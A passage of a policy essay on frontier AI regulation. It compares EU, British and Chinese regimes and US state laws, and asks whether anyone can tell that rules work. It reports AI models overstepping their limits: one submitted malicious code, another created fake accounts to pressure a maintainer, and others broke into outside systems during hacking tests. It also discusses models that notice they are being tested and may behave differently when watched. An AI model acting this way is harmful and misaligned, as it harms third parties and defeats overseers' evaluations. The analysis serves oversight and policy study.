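Later Chinese rules have mostly extended this system of content control. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate people, partly to limit emotional dependence. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but gives few details. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, is the fullest official treatment of catastrophic risk and discusses loss of control and weapons, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

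The Interim Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures also don't require separate approval for publishing weights, though developers have a commercial reason to register their models, because under the 2024 standard, companies building public services on someone else's model were to use a registered one. China requires approval before a company launches a hosted service, which it can switch off the next day, but has no comparable requirement for releasing weights, even though nobody can recall them.

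Other governments could still learn from China how many officials prior approval takes, how long companies wait, and whether companies tune their models to the test. Much of this will be hard to find out, since the Chinese regulator publishes the names of registered services but little about refusals or the reasons for them. A dangerous-capability review would also take longer than a set of questions. The EU's Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. At that pace, a regulator with a modest staff could review a few dozen frontier models a year, but probably not hundreds of chatbots.

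### Why the results will be hard to compare

The table shows where each design applies.

| | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer notifies the Commission, assesses risks and judges them acceptable | Nothing required; some developers offer access | Developer of a public service tests it and gets it registered |
| Who checks | Developer and outside evaluators, then the AI Office | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Provincial and national internet regulators |
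| What officials receive | Framework, Model Report and incident reports | Test results and whatever the developer shares | Self-assessment, question banks, keywords and algorithm details |
| What they can stop | Sale or use of a model in the EU | Nothing under a frontier AI law | Launch or operation of a public service |
| Main risks covered | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation | Similar, but without legal limits | Mainly illegal or politically unacceptable content |
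| Internal use | Partly, and in dispute | Only by agreement | Mostly outside the rules |
| Open weights | Covered, but officials can't recall copies | Institute can test them | No separate approval to publish |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's Code, given British officials access to their models and become subject to California's law. As with the American states, nobody could therefore say which government had made their models safer. Chinese services are more separate, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in China. But China also differs in nearly every other way, including the chips available, how important open weights are to the business and the state's hold over companies. A Chinese developer is also unlikely to fight its regulator in court. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can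 give the final interpretation, so it could be years before anyone knows how far the Act applies to internal testing.

The EU also has few frontier developers of its own. Its influence over American companies comes largely from the size of its market, so developers might leave a smaller country that copied the AI Act. That limits what most countries could learn from a European success. The Commission may also be slower to recall an American model if it expects the US government to retaliate, even if the law allows the recall.

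A narrower comparison, between the AI Security Institute's test results and the developer's own, would avoid some of these problems. The two often test the same model for the same dangers, and the developer has to describe its tests in the Model Report it sends to the EU's AI Office. If the institute regularly found abilities that developers had missed, the EU would have a strong reason to rely less on what developers report. But the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep the reports confidential, so at present the developer is most likely to have both sets of results.

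## Do AI laws spread through learning or through copying?

California, New York and Illinois adopted closely matching frontier AI laws in just over nine months. If legislators in New York and Illinois had studied California's results and liked them, this would be the kind of learning that the laboratories argument relies on. But governments also copy one another for reasons unrelated to results. Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments "policy diffusion" and have developed ways to test what drives it.

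### Four ways a policy can spread

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Learning: officials see that a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it for that reason.
- Economic competition: officials consider what their neighbours' rules do to their own economy. A city may put off a restaurant smoking ban if diners can drive to the next town, or adopt a common standard because uniformity pays.
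- Imitation: officials copy a government they want to resemble, whatever the policy does.
- Coercion: a more powerful government pushes them, for example by withholding money or overriding their laws.

A child who avoids the stove after seeing his brother burn a hand on it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because his brother did is imitating.

Researchers can often see only that one government acted and then its neighbour did. Shipan and Volden therefore looked for measures that would distinguish the mechanisms. They studied three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. For learning, they measured how much of a state's population already lived under a similar local law. For competition, they compared a city's population with that of cities within ten miles that had no such law. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest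 larger city had acted. For coercion, they checked whether the state had passed its own law or barred local ones.

All four mechanisms affected whether a city adopted the law. The odds of adoption rose by 49 percent for each additional tenth of the state's population that was covered, which was the measure of learning. A city was three times as likely to act if its nearest larger neighbour had done so, which was the measure of imitation. State preemption cut the odds by 94 percent. When Shipan and Volden put all the measures into one model, the learning effect shrank by about a fifth and the imitation effect by more than half, because much of the apparent imitation had been learning.

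Timing also helps distinguish learning from copying. A city that only wants to look like its neighbour is likely to act quickly or not at all, while evidence that a policy works stays useful for years. When Shipan and Volden lagged their measures by two years, the imitation effect fell by nearly half and the learning effect by less than a quarter.

The weak point is Shipan and Volden's measure of learning, which captures only the opportunity to learn. They defend it by pointing out that cities rarely repealed smoking laws and that health research later found the laws worked. For a policy whose effects nobody knows, the same measure would show that governments had followed one another, but not that they had learned whether the policy worked.

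### Did states copy the programmes that worked?

In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) used evidence of success directly. He studied changes that states made from 1998 to 2001 to the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children from poor families. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* that he compared states in pairs, treating one as the possible source of a policy and the other as the possible copier. Fifty states make 2,450 of these pairs a year. Volden tracked six components of each programme, including who was eligible, what it covered and how long families had to wait. He counted a possible case of copying whenever a state adopted something that the other state in the pair had the year before.

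States were more likely to copy successful children's health insurance programmes than failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and it mattered more to legislatures than to administrative agencies. States also tended to copy others with similar politics, populations and budgets, rather than simply their neighbours. This is good evidence for the laboratories argument, although children's health insurance was an easy case because states can count the children insured and the money spent.

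Boehmke points out in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* that the method can mistake coincidence for copying. If ten states independently abolish their waiting periods in different years, the last one matches the other nine and so appears to have copied each of them. Boehmke's remedy is to count only pairs in which the second state had something left to copy. The error could also create a false link between a state's success and how often it is copied, if the states with the best results happened to move first.

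### Three laws in nine months

Applying these tests to frontier AI starts with the dates.

| State | Governor signed the current text | Main duties begin | First official report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York | 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A year after California's |
| Illinois | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | By the start of 2029 |

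New York moved even earlier than the table suggests. Governor Hochul negotiated the changes as a condition of signing the original bill on 19 December 2025, almost two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a remarkably rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", California's influence on other states' laws. New York's negotiators could study SB 53's text and the arguments over it, but not its results.

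Illinois had a little more evidence. By July, SB 53 had been in force for six months, and legislators could see that the big developers were still doing business in California. That is useful evidence about the cost of compliance, but legislators could learn almost nothing from it about catastrophic risk.

The states' wish for uniform rules explains the convergence better. According to Capitol News Illinois, Illinois built on the other two laws to create a national standard, and lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the states have created that standard in practice, because developers will operate in those states as well as nationwide. Matching laws spare developers conflicting duties and give each state more influence than it would have alone. Because each state benefits from matching the others, this fits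 Shipan and Volden's category of economic competition, even though the states are cooperating. Imitation is less likely, because larger cities were less prone to it in the smoking study and New York has little need to look like California.

Federal pressure may have contributed. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an order threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation but did not stop the three frontier laws. The order could still have made a moderate law more attractive than a strict one, though the timing alone can't prove that.

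Governments can also legislate faster when they face the threat of preemption. North Carolina gave localities three months to pass smoking rules before a state ban on new local rules took effect. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. Shipan and Volden mention the case as a counterpoint to their main finding. A state that expects Congress to act soon may also prefer to legislate now and look at the evidence later, especially if it hopes to influence the federal law.

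### Shared people and shared wording

Governments may write similar rules without copying one another, because they face similar problems or have few words for describing AI, according to *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists in which governments record their AI systems. To show that a rule spread from one government to another, researchers need evidence of a connection, such as a borrowed template or a shared professional network.

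Frontier AI rules are connected in many ways. Wilson Sonsini writes that Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two. CSIS reports that key state legislators coordinated with each other, that many of the same campaign groups worked on the state bills and the EU's Code of Practice, and that some of these groups shared funders. Some experts were also involved in both California and the EU. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the report by California's advisers and was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. This looks a lot like Tyler and Gerken's account, in which networks, more than states, develop and spread policies.

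AI companies also proposed rules of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic published the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a proposal for legislators that would apply only to the largest developers. CSIS compared nine schemes, including this one, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. But Anthropic's proposal appeared while legislators were already debating the main state bills, and it lacks the security measures found in the other eight schemes. Leading companies had also made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Legislators could therefore have taken these ideas from several sources. They had good reason to choose duties that companies already knew how to carry out, but a company's willingness to accept a rule is weak evidence that the rule reduces risk.

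Copying can spread mistakes along with the rest of a text, as happened with the incident definition that missed the Hugging Face break-in.

Studies of AI bills in general find less copying than one would expect from the frontier laws. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills. These were written by a civil-rights group, by the conservative-leaning American Legislative Exchange Council and reportedly by Workday, a human-resources software company. No more than 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent, closely matched at least ten sentences of a model, which was the study's threshold for "highly similar". One of these, a bill in Congress, followed the civil-rights group's model almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security. The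 study didn't look for bills copied from other states' bills, and its data end before any of the frontier laws passed.

Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* compares states using more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. Legislators often reintroduced their own state's old bills or filed duplicates in the same session. They reused text from another state's earlier session only to a limited extent, though we would expect more of this if they were waiting for results from other states. Kim concludes that similar wording often reflects routine and symbolism rather than direct diffusion.

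States proposed a fair amount of variety in their frontier AI bills, but most of it never became law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that Massachusetts's S 2630 reproduces California's text, while most of the other states' frontier bills added provisions of their own.

### What legislators learned

The best case for learning starts with the veto of SB 1047. Legislators saw which provisions Newsom and the industry objected to, and both California and New York settled on milder laws. New York's legislators also dropped a rule for smaller models made by distillation. CSIS suggests they realised that developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models, which the rule would have missed. If so, they improved the law without having to test it first.

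But most of what legislators learned was what Livermore calls political information. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) also distinguishes between learning from political success and learning from policy success. Gilardi (2010) could study the two separately in cuts to unemployment benefits across 18 wealthy countries because governments publish unemployment rates and voters care about the issue. Legislators working on frontier AI can see who signs or vetoes a bill, but they have no measure like the unemployment rate to show whether the law is reducing catastrophic risk.

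Illinois did more than copy when it adopted its audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state adopted it despite fierce industry lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. But no state had tried such audits, so Illinois could not have learned that they work.

CSIS describes this history as states working as laboratories, with Congress now able to build on the bills that survived. This fairly describes how a bill becomes acceptable, which is useful to Congress because it needs a text that can pass. But bills lost their most controversial provisions through vetoes, lobbying and negotiation, often because the companies they would regulate objected. That process would remove a rule that annoyed developers just as readily whether or not the rule was useful.

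CSIS's account of the convergence also weakens the case that states are acting as laboratories. It suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts moving quickly towards California's version. The states settled on one version before there were any results to compare, whereas those in Volden's study chose among programmes whose results differed. CSIS also calls the widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator, and it cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored only 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management.

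Congress may repeat the pattern. The House draft of June 2026 adopts the same core duties and adds independent verification organisations, an idea that Virginia and Connecticut had only recently put into law. It appeared almost seven months before California's first official summaries were due.

### Is there a Brussels effect?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, either because companies follow them everywhere or because other governments copy them.

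There is little sign that American states copied the EU. CSIS points out that most state bills took their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. The states didn't adopt the EU's lower threshold, its broader list of risks or its wider definition of a serious incident. Dunne sees American law moving towards something like the AI Act, but he traces the resemblance to product-safety law, which the US and the EU have both used for decades: define the product, make someone responsible for it, check it before sale and report accidents. Governments that start from the same template can end up with similar laws without copying each other. Dunne also accepts that general-purpose models don't fit that template neatly.

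A Brussels effect through companies is more plausible. Many global firms applied the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, worldwide because running separate systems would have been inconvenient. If the AI Office persuaded a developer to retrain a model, Americans would probably get the safer version too. Disclosure doesn't spread so easily, because a developer can send its full Model Report to the AI Office in confidence and give California much less.

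CSIS cites Oxford research that found a great deal of overlap between companies' safety frameworks and the EU's Code. Companies may have been following the Code, or its drafters may have been following the companies, which had promised to write such frameworks more than a year before the Commission published it. Stronger evidence of EU influence would be a developer adopting a safeguard it had resisted, in order to satisfy the AI Office, and then keeping it in the models it offers Americans. It is early to expect such a case, because the office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.

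## Can anyone tell whether a frontier AI rule works?

A frontier AI rule works in steps: the developer changes its practices, its safeguards improve, fewer things go wrong, and the risk of a catastrophe falls. Researchers can check the early steps reasonably well, but they will probably never measure the fall in catastrophic risk directly. For example, if the AI Office persuaded a developer to adopt a safeguard it had resisted, we would know that the rule had changed the company's behaviour, but not that it had made a catastrophe less likely.

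### Why the usual comparisons fail

Economists often judge a law by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted the law with the change over the same period in a place that didn't. If road deaths fall by 12 percent in a state that makes seat belts compulsory and by 4 percent in a neighboring state that doesn't, economists attribute the other 8 percentage points to the law. The method assumes that road deaths would have fallen by the same percentage in both states without the law, and that the law had no effect in the neighboring state.

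Frontier AI rules can easily break the second assumption. Suppose a California rule leads a developer to improve its model, which cuts serious failures from 20 to 12 per million users. The developer sells the same model everywhere, so the rate in Texas also falls from 20 to 12. The estimated effect is (12 − 20) − (12 − 20) = 0, although the rule prevented 40% of the failures.

When no single neighbour is similar enough to the place with the law, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several places without the law, with weights chosen so that the average closely matches the first place's past record. This doesn't help here, because all of those places use the improved model too.

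Researchers could compare companies instead, but the results would be hard to interpret. The American state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller developers might serve as the comparison group. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the small ones differ from the large ones in many ways besides which rules apply to them. A growing company may also prepare for the duties before they apply, and the large companies must follow several governments' rules at once. SB 53's rules on frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers all took effect on the same day, so even if there were a clear improvement, another state couldn't tell from it which rules to copy.

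The remaining option is to compare a company's incidents before and after a law takes effect, but its models may also change in that time. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and had replaced it with Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. If incidents fell over a year, the cause could be the law, the newer models or a change in how customers used them. Even if incidents rose, the law might have prevented a larger rise.

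### How little a clean record proves

Suppose five developers operate under a rule for two years, or ten developer-years, without a catastrophe. If each developer has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record can't rule out a yearly risk of 26 percent per developer. People may have good reasons to believe that the risk is much lower, but those reasons have to come from other evidence. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 percent from the record alone would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years with five developers.

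Comparing two rules takes far more data. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent under a lax rule (*p*₁) and 0.5 percent under a strict one (*p*₂), with an average of *p̄*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs this many developer-years in each group:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

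The study would need about 4,700 developer-years under each rule. With five developers under each rule, it would last about 940 years, and we would expect around 70 catastrophes during that time.

A legislator can't wait for that, but she can work out how much the evidence should change her view. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the strict rule halves a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe per developer and that it does nothing. Two years of evidence from five developers would leave her far from certain either way. If there were no catastrophes, she should put the chance that the rule works at 51 percent, and if there were one, she should put it at 34 percent.

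In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth. By the same calculation, nine successes are compatible with a 28 percent chance of failure per launch.

Detecting a rule's effect takes much less data when the events are more frequent. If a rule halved the rate of a kind of incident that happens ten times per developer-year, about five developer-years in each group would be enough to detect the reduction, provided the incidents were independent.

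### Incidents and near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In July 2026, during a hacking test by Britain's AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

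If the runs were independent, those figures suggest that the model's true rate is between 11 and 35 percent. No one can estimate the rate of catastrophes this well, but the estimate applies to one task, with internet access on and the safeguards of Anthropic's public models off. Near misses and catastrophes may also have different causes. For example, a rule that made test environments more secure could prevent this kind of incident without making it harder to steal a model's weights.

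The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Staff found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. They found the fourth only because they came across transcripts the search had missed while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

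A good reporting rule can therefore make the record look worse. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents a year and notices a quarter of them, so it reports 10. If a new rule cuts the incidents to 20 and leads the developer to notice three-quarters of them, the developer will report 15. An official who saw only the reports would conclude that incidents had risen by half.

Related incidents provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. All four Claude cases happened in tests built by the same partner, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. Statistically, they are closer to one event than to four, so a study that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of its results.

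Near misses can still change how developers assess risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. Neither rating is quantified, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. A company that had looked less carefully might have kept the "very low" rating.

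As of early December 2026, the public record consists mainly of accounts that companies and AISI chose to publish. California's first official summary is due in January, but it may leave out cases like these because SB 53's definition is narrow. To compare companies, officials would need a common definition of a near miss and a measure of how much testing and use each company had searched.

### Documents, audits and people inside

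Published safety frameworks record what a developer promises, and risk reports record what it believes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments that the company is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from reversible threats and from irreversible ones. It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Publishing these arguments is useful because critics can challenge them. But readers can't easily tell whether a report is persuasive because the company is safe or because its staff argue well.

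Audits check whether a developer kept its promises, not whether the promises were good enough. Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028, so they have produced no data yet. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new California laws. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 2027, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires a developer to be audited. If only confident companies volunteer, the results will make the industry look better than it is.

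Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of its documents. A regulator may learn more from one credible report with supporting evidence than from a hundred-page framework. The number of reports is less useful, because a company with none may be well run or its staff may be too frightened to report, and California protects only some of the employees who might notice a problem. There are no official figures on such reports in California yet.

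Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They can see whether staff follow the framework and ask for records that the company might not have thought to provide. Ordinary reviewers have much less access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to go on, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

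Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff get employee-like access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. This arrangement is probably the most promising new source of evidence, but evaluators who depend on a company's continued cooperation may soften their criticism, and the companies that invite them in may already be the more careful ones. It is only weeks old, so there is no record yet of evaluators finding a danger and getting a company to act on it.

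### Tests on models that suspect a test

Pre-release tests measure what a model can do and how it behaves in situations the testers choose. They produce far more data than incidents do. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research.

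A pass on an alignment evaluation is hard to trust when the model considers that it might be in one. AISI reported in December 2026 that Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of cases.

At worst, this would make a pass almost useless as evidence of safety. Imagine an unsafe model that misbehaves in 80 percent of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 96 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2 percent of them. It would pass 96.8 percent of tests, while a safe model would pass all of them.

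However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a more relevant figure from Anthropic's audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, tools that read the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such estimates, a regulator who sees test results improve from one model to the next can't be sure that behaviour has improved too.

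Tests are better at exposing a dangerous model than at proving that a rule has made models safe. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

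Deeper access could help evaluators tell whether a model passed a test only because it detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to be able to examine and alter a model's internal workings. They could then try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

The test record also has gaps, because testing in Britain is voluntary. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic bypassed the AI Security Institute (AISI) for the first time with this model. If companies decide which models to submit, a change in the average result may reflect their choices more than any change in safety. Many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are also weakening, some faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends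 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

### Should rules wait for evidence?

Opponents of SB 1047 asked for evidence before regulation. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took a more qualified position in 2024, arguing that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

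Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can block the rules that would produce that evidence. Developers hold most of the information and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a court may later see the document. The available evidence is also biased toward harms that are easy to measure and have happened before.

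Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registering models, assessing risks, recording the use of computing power and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine, while Britain and the US federal government each fully met one, by having an AI institute.

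Critics usually object that paperwork is a burden and leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the information persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended. Their answer about the burden is convincing for large companies. It gives less assurance that the documents will be honest, so Casper and colleagues also want outside assessments and courts that can compare one developer's records with another's.

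Newsom's own advisers, Bommasani among them, reached a similar conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* starts from what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": early rules may turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof may leave it too late to prevent the harm. It proposes to generate evidence through disclosure, roughly as follows:

1. Developers publish information about their training data, safety and security practices, tests before release, and the effects of their models in use.
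2. Independent evaluators check these claims, with legal protection for research done in good faith.
3. Whistleblower laws protect employees who reveal what the company left out.
4. A reporting system collects harms that appear after release.
5. Officials use the results to find gaps in existing law and to revise who and what the rules cover.

The advisers drew on two industries that had kept such knowledge to themselves. ExxonMobil's researchers made projections of global warming that were 63 to 83 percent accurate, while the company publicly treated the subject as speculative. Tobacco companies hid their own research, and weaker federal rules then overrode the states' attempts to respond. The advisers concluded that disclosure is necessary but must be independently verified. SB 53 drew on their disclosure proposals but did not require outside evaluation.

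Disclosure can show whether developers keep their promises and which safeguards fail, but it can't supply 4,700 developer-years of data. Anyone who requires observed catastrophes before limiting what developers may do is therefore asking for data that will never arrive in time. The advisers accept a wider range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Harm from AI is harder to predict, however, because physicists understand bombs much better than anyone understands frontier models, and experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

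Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting, as Moses recounts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps two months later. The order came after a summer of publicised break-ins by AI agents and more than three months before SB 53's first official summaries were due. If evidence changed Newsom's mind, most of it probably came from incidents that SB 53 didn't require anyone to report.

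## Does having different rules protect against one mistaken rulebook?

If officials can't tell for years whether a frontier AI rule works, they may all enforce a bad one without knowing it. A single worldwide rule would expose every developer to the same error, so governments that can't tell which rule is mistaken might be safer using several, just as an investor who can't tell which of five companies will fail buys some shares in each. This reason for having different rules holds even if governments never learn from each other.

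### One rule for the world's banks

The law professor Roberta Romano makes this case about banking in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019). The Basel Accords set international standards for bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs its losses. The opening sentence of the first accord, of July 1988, stated the aim of "international convergence", according to Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015).

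The Basel accords give each kind of asset a risk weight, and a bank needs less capital to hold assets with a lower weight. Under American rules adopted in 2001, which anticipated the second accord, a bank typically needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities backed by such loans. With the same capital, it could hold two and a half times as much in securities as in loans.

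Banks in many countries followed the Basel rules, so they had the same reason to buy the securities. They often paid for them by issuing short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. In January 2007, $1.2 trillion of this debt was outstanding, and close to half the sponsors were outside the United States. When more American borrowers began to default, lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad loans, so they stopped renewing the debt. Banks then had to sell assets at the same time, which drove prices down further. Romano adds that a mistake in a shared rule is slow to correct, because many countries have to agree on the revision while banks keep inventing new products.

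Risk weights were only part of the reason banks grew alike. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, share Romano's worry about banks that resemble one another. According to *Appreciating diversity*, they also think banks would grow alike without any regulation. A government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together, so each bank is safer making the same bets as the rest. Different rules therefore don't guarantee different behaviour. AI companies may also grow alike under different rules, because they hire one another's staff and copy methods that work.

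### Departures by permission

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Romano proposed keeping the Basel standards but letting a country ask to depart from them. Other countries' regulators would review the request. If they approved it, they would monitor the departure's effect on the global financial system and withdraw permission if it increased the risk of a crisis. Regulators would find out which rules work in which circumstances, and a mistake in the common standard would no longer affect every bank.

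One objection is that letting countries depart from a shared standard invites a race to weaker rules. If one country lets its banks hold less capital, they can lend more cheaply and take business from banks elsewhere, which then ask their own governments to lower their requirements too. Each request may look modest, but granting them all could undo the standard.

Peer review is a partial answer, because unfair competition would hurt the reviewers' own banks. But governments could trade approvals, and monitoring helps only if regulators can see the risk rising in time. Romano emphasises how uncertain regulators are about defining and measuring that risk.

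The safeguard would be weaker still for frontier AI. If a government allowed a developer to publish a model's weights, withdrawing permission a year later would not undo the release. Reviewers would have to decide before the release, with less evidence. Requests to be stricter than the common standard are less likely to start a race to loosen rules, though a stricter rule can also be mistaken.

### Five rulebooks

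Suppose any rulebook has a 20 percent chance of being seriously wrong. If five jurisdictions share one rulebook, there is a 20 percent chance that all five have seriously wrong rules. If each writes its own and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, but the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

When the damage stays local, an average of one jurisdiction in five is harmed whether they share a rulebook or have independent ones. Independent rulebooks make a disaster everywhere at once very unlikely, which helps if the jurisdictions that escape can help the others. Suppose that damage rises with the square of the number of jurisdictions hit, so that one failure causes 1 unit of damage and five together cause 25. The expected damage is then 5 units with a common rulebook and 1.8 with independent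 ones.

When one error is enough to harm everybody, as in a weakest-link problem, replacing a common rulebook with five independent ones raises the chance of harm from 20 to 67 percent. To be as safe as the common rulebook, each of the five would need to have only about a 4.4 percent chance of error. A common rulebook might also be better written, since five governments could pool their experts.

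Real rulebooks fall somewhere between identical and independent. In the table, each rulebook still has a 20 percent overall chance of error, but part of that chance can come from a single mistake that all five share.

| Chance of a shared mistake | All five wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 2% | 2% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

A small overlap between rulebooks removes most of the protection. With a 2 percent chance of a shared mistake, all five rulebooks are about 60 times as likely to be wrong together as if they were independent, while the chance that at least one is wrong barely falls. Governments that copy most of a law and vary the details could therefore get little protection from diversity while still running much of the risk that at least one of them is wrong.

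### Missing safeguards and wasted effort

These figures also depend on whether each developer must follow one rulebook or several. If the error is a missing safeguard, a developer that must follow all five rulebooks goes without it only if all five omit it. If five developers each follow a different rulebook, a single omission leaves one of them without the safeguard.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how overlapping rules can help, since the EU's wider definition covered an incident that California's did not. New York's and Illinois's laws would not have covered it either, because they use California's definition.

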